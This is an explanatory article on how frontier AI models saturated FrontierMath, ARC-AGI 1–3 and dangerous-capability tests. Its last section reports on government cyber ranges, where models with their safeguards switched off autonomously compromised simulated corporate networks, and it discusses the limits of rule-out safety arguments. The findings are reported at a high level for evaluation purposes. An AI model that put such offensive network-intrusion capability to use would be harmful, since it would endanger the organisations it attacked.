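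The powers of 6 pass this test for p = 5. The values at positions 0 and 5 are 1 and 7,776, which differ by a multiple of 25, and the values at positions 0 and 25 differ by a multiple of 125. The powers of 2 fail. Their values at positions 0 and 5 are 1 and 32, which don't differ by a multiple of 5, and neither do the values at positions 0 and 25. For powers of a single number, that number must leave remainder 1 when divided by p. The sequence in the sample is more complicated, so the solver has to work out the corresponding rule, but the answer is still one prime number.

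Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch held a meeting where mathematicians revised their problems to resist current AI strategies. Judges there awarded a prize based partly on which problems they expected AI to take longest to solve, according to Epoch's invitation. Epoch thought some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades", as quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

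### What mathematicians expected

In interviews that Epoch AI published around the launch, the competition expert Evan Chen said that specialised fields suffer from "a lack of training material". Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, estimated that many research areas have about a dozen relevant papers. This suggests that a problem should be hard for a machine if it takes specialists a long time and little in the training data resembles it. Epoch noted possible ways around the shortage, such as generating training data with automatic proof checkers.

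Tao called the FrontierMath problems "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, solving them without a real expert would take something like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said the ones he saw looked like things he "had no idea how to solve". Wolf (2025) also quotes Tao as predicting that the problems would "resist AIs for several years", but that prediction isn't among the remarks in Epoch's announcement.

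They expected research as a whole to take AI longer. Tao did not expect AI to do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years. Richard Borcherds, a third Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. He also recalled strong chess players telling him decades earlier that computers would soon stop improving.

### From 2% to 98%

At launch, none of the six models Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems, even though they could write and run Python code. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its model o3.

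Such scores were hard to interpret. OpenAI said that its smaller o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems with Python, but the model scored only 11% with Epoch's own harness, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of problems. GPT-5 had the best score in Epoch's tests in September 2025, at 24.8%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

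Scores on Tier 4 started later and rose faster:

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | Epoch's harness |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Epoch's harness; same score on the web app with search |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Epoch's harness |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Epoch's staff used the ChatGPT website |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch's test before release |
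| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | Its own tools, no token limit |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Epoch's harness, corrected problems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | OpenAI's figure, corrected problems |

Part of the rise came from letting models use more tokens (word fragments). In November 2025 Epoch multiplied its token limit by ten because models increasingly ran out before answering. The limit is now a million tokens per problem, including what the model reads. The last score in the table, 98%, is the best that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* achieved at any effort setting. It missed one of the 41 corrected Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private. Tier 4 scores had risen from 6% to saturation in fourteen months.

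### Errors in 42% of the problems

The jump from 48% to 88% in the table is misleading because Epoch AI changed the test in between. At launch, Epoch estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version of June 12, which addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

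In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If a perfect solver would have been marked wrong on all of these problems, it would have scored only 60–65% on the old private set. AI co-mathematician's 48% would then mean it solved 74–79% of the sound problems, so the real improvement over the next few weeks was probably much smaller than 40 points.

The errors also undermine an earlier estimate of what models couldn't do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It assumed that at most 10% contained errors and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. But 42% contained errors, so if models had earned no credit on faulty problems, they had already solved nearly all of the remaining 58%. The true share may be lower, since a model can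 sometimes match the answer key on a faulty problem, but much of the apparent difficulty probably came from errors in the key.

A problem with a wrong answer key looks like a hard problem, as happened in Humanity's Last Exam. Such errors are harder to catch in research-level problems because few people can check them. Several models correctly solved one public problem as Epoch worded it before Epoch noticed that the wording was wrong.

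### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many contributors didn't know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch withholds. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role and received it shortly before the o3 announcement, but still didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them.

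In January 2025 a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that most contractors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open and that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was accurate but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" without its own test on withheld problems.

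Later results give little sign that access inflated the scores. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those and 50% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. On Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI had all the questions but not all the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. The problems OpenAI had access to may also differ from the others in difficulty or in how many errors they contain. Claude Fable 5's result is more convincing because Anthropic's model reached 88% on Tier 4 without OpenAI's exclusive access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13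 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

### How models solved the problems

Some of the mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems have read the models' solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, then solved a harder version he suggested. Jay Pantone found that models had solved two of his problems validly, but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently skipped much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about.

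These cases show why the time an expert needs is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model. A specialist may spend weeks on a problem because they don't know a useful result from elsewhere, while a model may have read it or can look it up. A mathematician also wants a proof, which the grading doesn't require. Shortcuts don't always work, though. In January 2026 one author thought models were failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

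### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argued in May that the usual design for a reasoning test was obsolete. Designers would have to give up at least one of its four features: text-only questions, easy grading, tasks that take a few hours, and experts who do better than the machine. Using open problems means giving up the last, because human experts haven't solved them either.

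By then Epoch had a pilot set of open problems, which it released in January 2026 and expanded to 50 by the end of July. These problems have no answer key, so a custom program called a *verifier* checks each proposed solution. One problem asks for a *Hadamard matrix* of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but nobody knew how to construct such a grid.

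In August, Epoch provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher credited Claude and three people with the solution. The same month, a team used AI to help solve the inverse Galois problem for the group M23, which concerns the symmetries of equations. Epoch first credited only people, because a team member said separating the human and AI reasoning would be practically impossible. In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for such cases, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

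Epoch AI has also removed problems from the set. One was the first that AI solved, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had failed to prove since 2019. Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* says Brian planned to publish the solution, but Epoch later dropped the problem as not notable enough. It removed two others because their verifiers might miss correct solutions, and another because the object it required might be too large to check.

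Meanwhile, AI produced important results outside any benchmark. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In September OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240.

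### Can an open problem be used twice?

Announcements like these show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues were an exception. They tested AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems, and it slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

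Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to measure how often models could solve Erdős problems under fixed conditions. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists 652 as unsolved. Some are central to their fields and others have merely been forgotten, so Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

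GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. On its own, that difference could easily be luck. Epoch then ran Astra again, with some larger budgets and different settings. It solved the same two problems every time (six of six attempts and four of four), and each solution cost less than $300. So for one model and a fixed budget, the result looks fairly repeatable.

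Larger budgets brought the number of solved problems to five. One was Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved him wrong. It succeeded in only two of four attempts, and those two cost $405 and $1,384. Attempts on all the problems cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

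A model's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because some problems may be unsolvable as posed. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems in its verifier-based set have no solution of the required form, so the highest possible score is unknown. Problems stated in Lean mostly avoid this because a disproof also counts, but a model may find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

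Comparing models over several years is the biggest difficulty, because published solutions end up in the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping the problems with published solutions and comparing all models on the rest. But dropping the five that Astra solved would be adversarial filtering against Astra, which would necessarily score zero on the remaining 63.

A project called First Proof avoids some of this by using results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so the organisers know that every problem is solvable and roughly how hard it is. But its second round needed 30 referees to grade 39 submissions, and AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

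## ARC-AGI, puzzles and games meant to be new to every model

Once someone publishes the solution to an open problem, later models may have been trained on it. In 2019 François Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a test built around puzzles that were new to every program and needed no special knowledge. He and his colleagues at ARC Prize added a second version in 2025 and a third in 2026, as models caught up.

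### Intelligence as efficient learning

Suppose two players reach the same standard at a game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50 million. A tournament would rate them equally. Chollet would call the first player far more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to roughly

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

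*Priors* are what the system knew before it started, and *experience* is its practice at the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test departs from what the system practised. The full formula also includes the level of skill reached and averages over many tasks. On this view, we can't infer much about intelligence from a high score unless we also know how much prior knowledge and practice the system had.

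A test designer therefore has to limit both priors and experience. Chollet limited the priors to *core knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology for what people grasp from early childhood, such as that objects hold together as they move, or the difference between inside and outside. He limited experience by giving every puzzle its own rule and only a few examples of it.

Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before the rule applies and one after. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the "after" grid for a new case, with every cell right. Here is a simple puzzle of this kind:

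- In the first example, a black grid contains a green square outline and a green L. Afterwards, the inside of the square is yellow and nothing else has changed.
- In the second example, the grid contains two green outlines, one of which has a gap in its side. Afterwards, only the unbroken one is yellow inside.
- The test grid contains a green line that wanders around until it meets itself, next to a green U.

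Most people would colour the area inside the loop and leave the U alone. A program that had learned "squares turn yellow inside" would fail, because the test grid has no squares.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version. The paper also argues that the puzzles should, in theory, be hard for machines. Each puzzle is unique, so a program can't memorise the answers, and each has only a few examples, too few for statistical pattern-matching.

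### ARC-AGI-1 and the arrival of reasoning models

The first contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. It tried combinations of hand-written basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an enclosed area, until one turned every example input into the right output. Most entries worked this way for the next three years. By Chollet's standard they showed little intelligence, because people had supplied most of the relevant knowledge.

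Larger language models didn't do much better, even as extra training data raised their scores on nearly every other benchmark. ARC Prize reports that the newest models still did badly in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first. This is the best evidence for Chollet's theory, which implied that stored knowledge would not be enough.

The 2024 contest offered more than $1 million in prizes, and the best entry scored 53.5%. The main advance was *test-time training*, in which a program briefly trains its neural network on the examples in each puzzle before answering it. Programmers usually create extra examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours.

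On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a much higher score for OpenAI's o3. o3 was a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, so it can propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it fails. According to Chollet's announcement, o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

Only the expensive run reached the 85% required for the contest's grand prize. It still could not have won, because entries had to run offline on limited hardware and winners had to publish their code. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested had also trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had published those puzzles for training, but a person can solve the test without them.

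In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found that people averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles. Even o3's cheaper run scored higher, though on a different set of puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years, although no contest entry reached 85%.

### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules with more parts. A solver might have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that one shape stands for an instruction about another. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and ARC Prize used the results to make sure people could solve every one. The average time rose to about 300 seconds.

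Earlier methods did poorly. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with a score of 24%, using test-time training and many computer-generated puzzles. The team spent only $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, described the *refinement loop* as the defining theme of that year. In a typical version:

1. A model proposes a rule and writes it as a short program.
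2. The computer runs the program on the example inputs.
3. It compares the results with the correct outputs and reports the differences to the model.
4. The model revises the program, and the cycle repeats until every example comes out right or the budget runs out.
5. The computer runs the final program on the test grid.

The loop works because it can test each program on the examples that come with the puzzle. It can still go wrong, since a program may fit all the examples but use the wrong rule. In the green puzzle, for instance, "fill every unbroken square" fits both examples.

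The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by building a loop around the model, which also raised the price per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. IntuitionLabs dates the verified result to December 5, 2025, and puts Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, at 69–75%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The five best models are now within two points of one another.

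Contest entries caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize in December 2026 with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, and that three other teams also passed 85%. So a program that met the contest's conditions beat ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. General-purpose models had passed 85% at least six months earlier.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strong entries, which used an open Chinese model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest graphics cards. Several agents wrote and tested programs separately, then a "refiner" inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design, training and engineering choices rather than any single one.

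### Practising for new puzzles

ARC Prize kept the official test puzzles private and made each one different from the rest. But the private puzzles still resembled the public ones in style. A developer could exploit this by having a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may be close to one the model has already practised.

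ARC Prize believes this happened with both early versions, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt includes neither the test's name nor the colour each number stands for. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the test's colour code.

That is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, though it doesn't show how much they helped. The model could have learned the colour code from a few web pages, which would not teach it to solve unfamiliar puzzles. But the 2025 contest winner openly relied on artificial puzzles, so this kind of practice clearly can help.

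In Chollet's formula, such practice increases experience and reduces generalisation difficulty, so the same score indicates less intelligence. ARC Prize concluded that future private tests would have to differ in kind from anything the public could see.

### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

The third version, launched on March 25, 2026, consists of small video games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win.

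The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The earlier puzzles mainly tested the ability to form a theory, because they supplied all the evidence at the start.

ARC Prize set up a small game studio and barred it from using letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go" in its games. The team considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. Levels also had to be hard enough that random play won less than once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for the tutorials.

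Only 25 games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and reserves 55 fully private ones for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

Ten people tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means each game had some testers who finished it, not that a typical person could finish them all. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

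### How the games are scored

ARC Prize counts how many actions a player needs, because it wants to penalise blind trial and error. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline, so any level it completes earns at least 4%.

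Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, as slowly as the rules allow, would score 4% on that level and 4% × 1/15, or about 0.27%, overall.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. They had barely got past the tutorials. The next versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

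### What the standard harness threw away

ARC Prize wanted to test models without special help because it was concerned that using a harness built for these games would measure the skill of whoever built the harness. It gave the model no tools. In the prompt, it told the model to win and explained that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

Early tests supported that concern. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own history with code. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

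In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes, both in the standard harness. First, OpenAI's models do most of their thinking in private reasoning that isn't part of the reply, and the harness discarded it after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

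OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning. The other, *compaction*, summarises a history that gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about one-sixth as much text.

ARC Prize lists only the 7.8% score for Sol on the semi-private games. If the settings had helped there in the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22%, but this is a rough guess because the private games are harder and quite different.

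Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general-purpose settings fair if every customer could use them and the developer reported them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses: the original kind, which it calls Standard, and a "Provider Adapter" with each company's own memory features.

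### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, less than two months after Sol. The table compares its two scores on the semi-private games with those of other models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
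| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's interface may already have had memory features that were missing from the interface ARC Prize used for OpenAI's model. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal.

Memory made a large difference to Astra's score at every reasoning setting. The model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the adapter, even with no extra reasoning. ARC Prize reported that on games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus bonuses.

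The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it.

The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person who lost every unwritten thought after each move would probably do much worse than the baseline too.

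The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's higher score to the harness. That explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but it can't explain the 99.9% by itself, because Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, and on easier games. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness. If a test measured something dangerous, a jump that large between successive models would leave little time for warning.

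Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This would strongly support The Next Web's view if it held on private games, but outside developers can normally try only the public ones. ARC Prize's own demonstration program scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize set the bar at human-level action efficiency, averaged over private games the system had never seen. Astra met it on the semi-private set in just over five months using the adapter, but no model has met it with the standard harness. According to the launch paper, official scores would not use any harness, so the five-month result depends on a rule that ARC Prize changed after launch, though for good reasons.

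### Why action efficiency stopped separating people from models

Before launch, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish, because they would explore much more before winning.

In the adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation had been wrong about leading models, though it still held for brute-force programs. Models tended either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

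The scoring rules probably contributed to this. ARC Prize counts only moves in the game, so a model can consider any number of plans before it moves. The extra computation costs money but doesn't add to the count. A player who understands the game's rules and can plan a short route will waste few moves. Computers were already good at that kind of search in chess, so the hard part was working out the game's rules.

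Astra's notes show that it did this by inventing a compact notation for each game, which recorded where objects were, how long each movable part was and which changes to make in which order. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

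The strongest contest entries also relied on written notes and code. Frieder's agents tested ideas in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs to files. That system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

Smaller models still do very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. So ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models from smaller ones, though no longer from each other when they have their usual memory.

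### Real advances or removable handicaps?

ARC Prize argues that scores on the ARC-AGI series reflected important changes in AI as they happened. It says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when reasoning models arrived, and that rising scores on ARC-AGI-2 tracked the improvement that made coding agents useful.

A sceptic could say that models took each version of ARC-AGI with a handicap, and that scores jumped once somebody removed it. Early language models had to answer without first working through the puzzle. Later ones had no process for repeatedly checking their ideas, and on ARC-AGI-3 they couldn't access their earlier reasoning.

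These accounts are compatible, because removing a handicap can be a real advance. Reasoning clearly improved performance beyond ARC-AGI-1, since o3 also made the first big jump on FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-1 had therefore exposed a general weakness in earlier models.

The sceptic is right that the standard harness partly measured a weakness customers never encountered, because ChatGPT and Codex already used the memory settings. But those settings don't explain the improvement from Sol to Astra, which also appears in the standard harness.

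The gain on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to judge. The part that came from refinement loops should carry over to other work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming. Practice on artificial grid puzzles probably carries over much less, and only the developers know how much of it their models had.

The same doubt applies to Astra. OpenAI says in its launch announcement that the two settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement covers the harness, not the training data. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of invented games between March and September. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did, and the private games were designed to make such practice less useful. Still, counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game and leaves out earlier practice, which Chollet's formula also includes.

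ARC Prize said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after Astra's result it repeated that it was not claiming the model was an AGI. This fits Chollet's definition of an AGI as a system that could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. A set of small games with fixed rules tests only a few of those skills.

The foundation has already had to change its account of what machines can't yet do. In its launch paper, it said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well beyond current methods. By December 2026, according to Faisal, the organisers were citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude as a sign of what models could do once somebody had stated a problem formally. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will instead test whether models can come up with new ideas.

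## Tests of dangerous capabilities that models have outgrown

Developers and governments use *dangerous-capability evaluations* to test whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, helping an amateur make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research on its own. Developers use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. In 2025 and 2026, models outgrew many of these tests too.

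### How a failed test supports a claim of safety

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

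Testers can't let a model loose on real power stations to find out. A developer can instead make a *rule-out argument*:

1. Any model that could cause the harm could also pass a certain easier test.
2. The testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.
3. The model failed the test.
4. Therefore the model can't cause the harm.

The argument works only if the model fails the test. Because the test is easier than causing the harm, a model that passes may still be harmless. The developer then has to find a harder test or other evidence, or protect the model as if it were dangerous.

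A model's failure on a test can also mislead. The model may be able to cause the harm without the skill being tested, much as language models resolved the pronouns in Levesque's test without the reasoning he expected. Or the testers may have used a poor harness. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap.

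Luck matters as well, because testers can make only a few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten independent attempts in a row 35% of the time. An attacker who can try fifty times with the same model will almost certainly succeed at least once.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It started with questions in a chat window and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports.

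These challenges test skills one at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

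Mythos Preview failed to solve another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. A rule-out argument based on the earlier version would therefore no longer have held, even though no new model had come out.

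The Last Ones range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI did not conclude that Mythos Preview could break into any company. AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing the best models from one another, and it built harder ones.

The hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges had contained a deliberate way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to see whether models could find a way in that nobody had put there on purpose.

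AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

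*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions should be less willing to attack. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had only one narrow goal. A setup error also let the models reach protected systems from their starting position, without first breaking into the outer ones.

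Most of these caveats limit what the result implies about real companies. The setup error also affects the test itself, since it let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant them to solve. But it probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI also noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

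Models have not outgrown every cyber test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular scored the model at 100% on individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for Sol, and at 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored only 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could threaten real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

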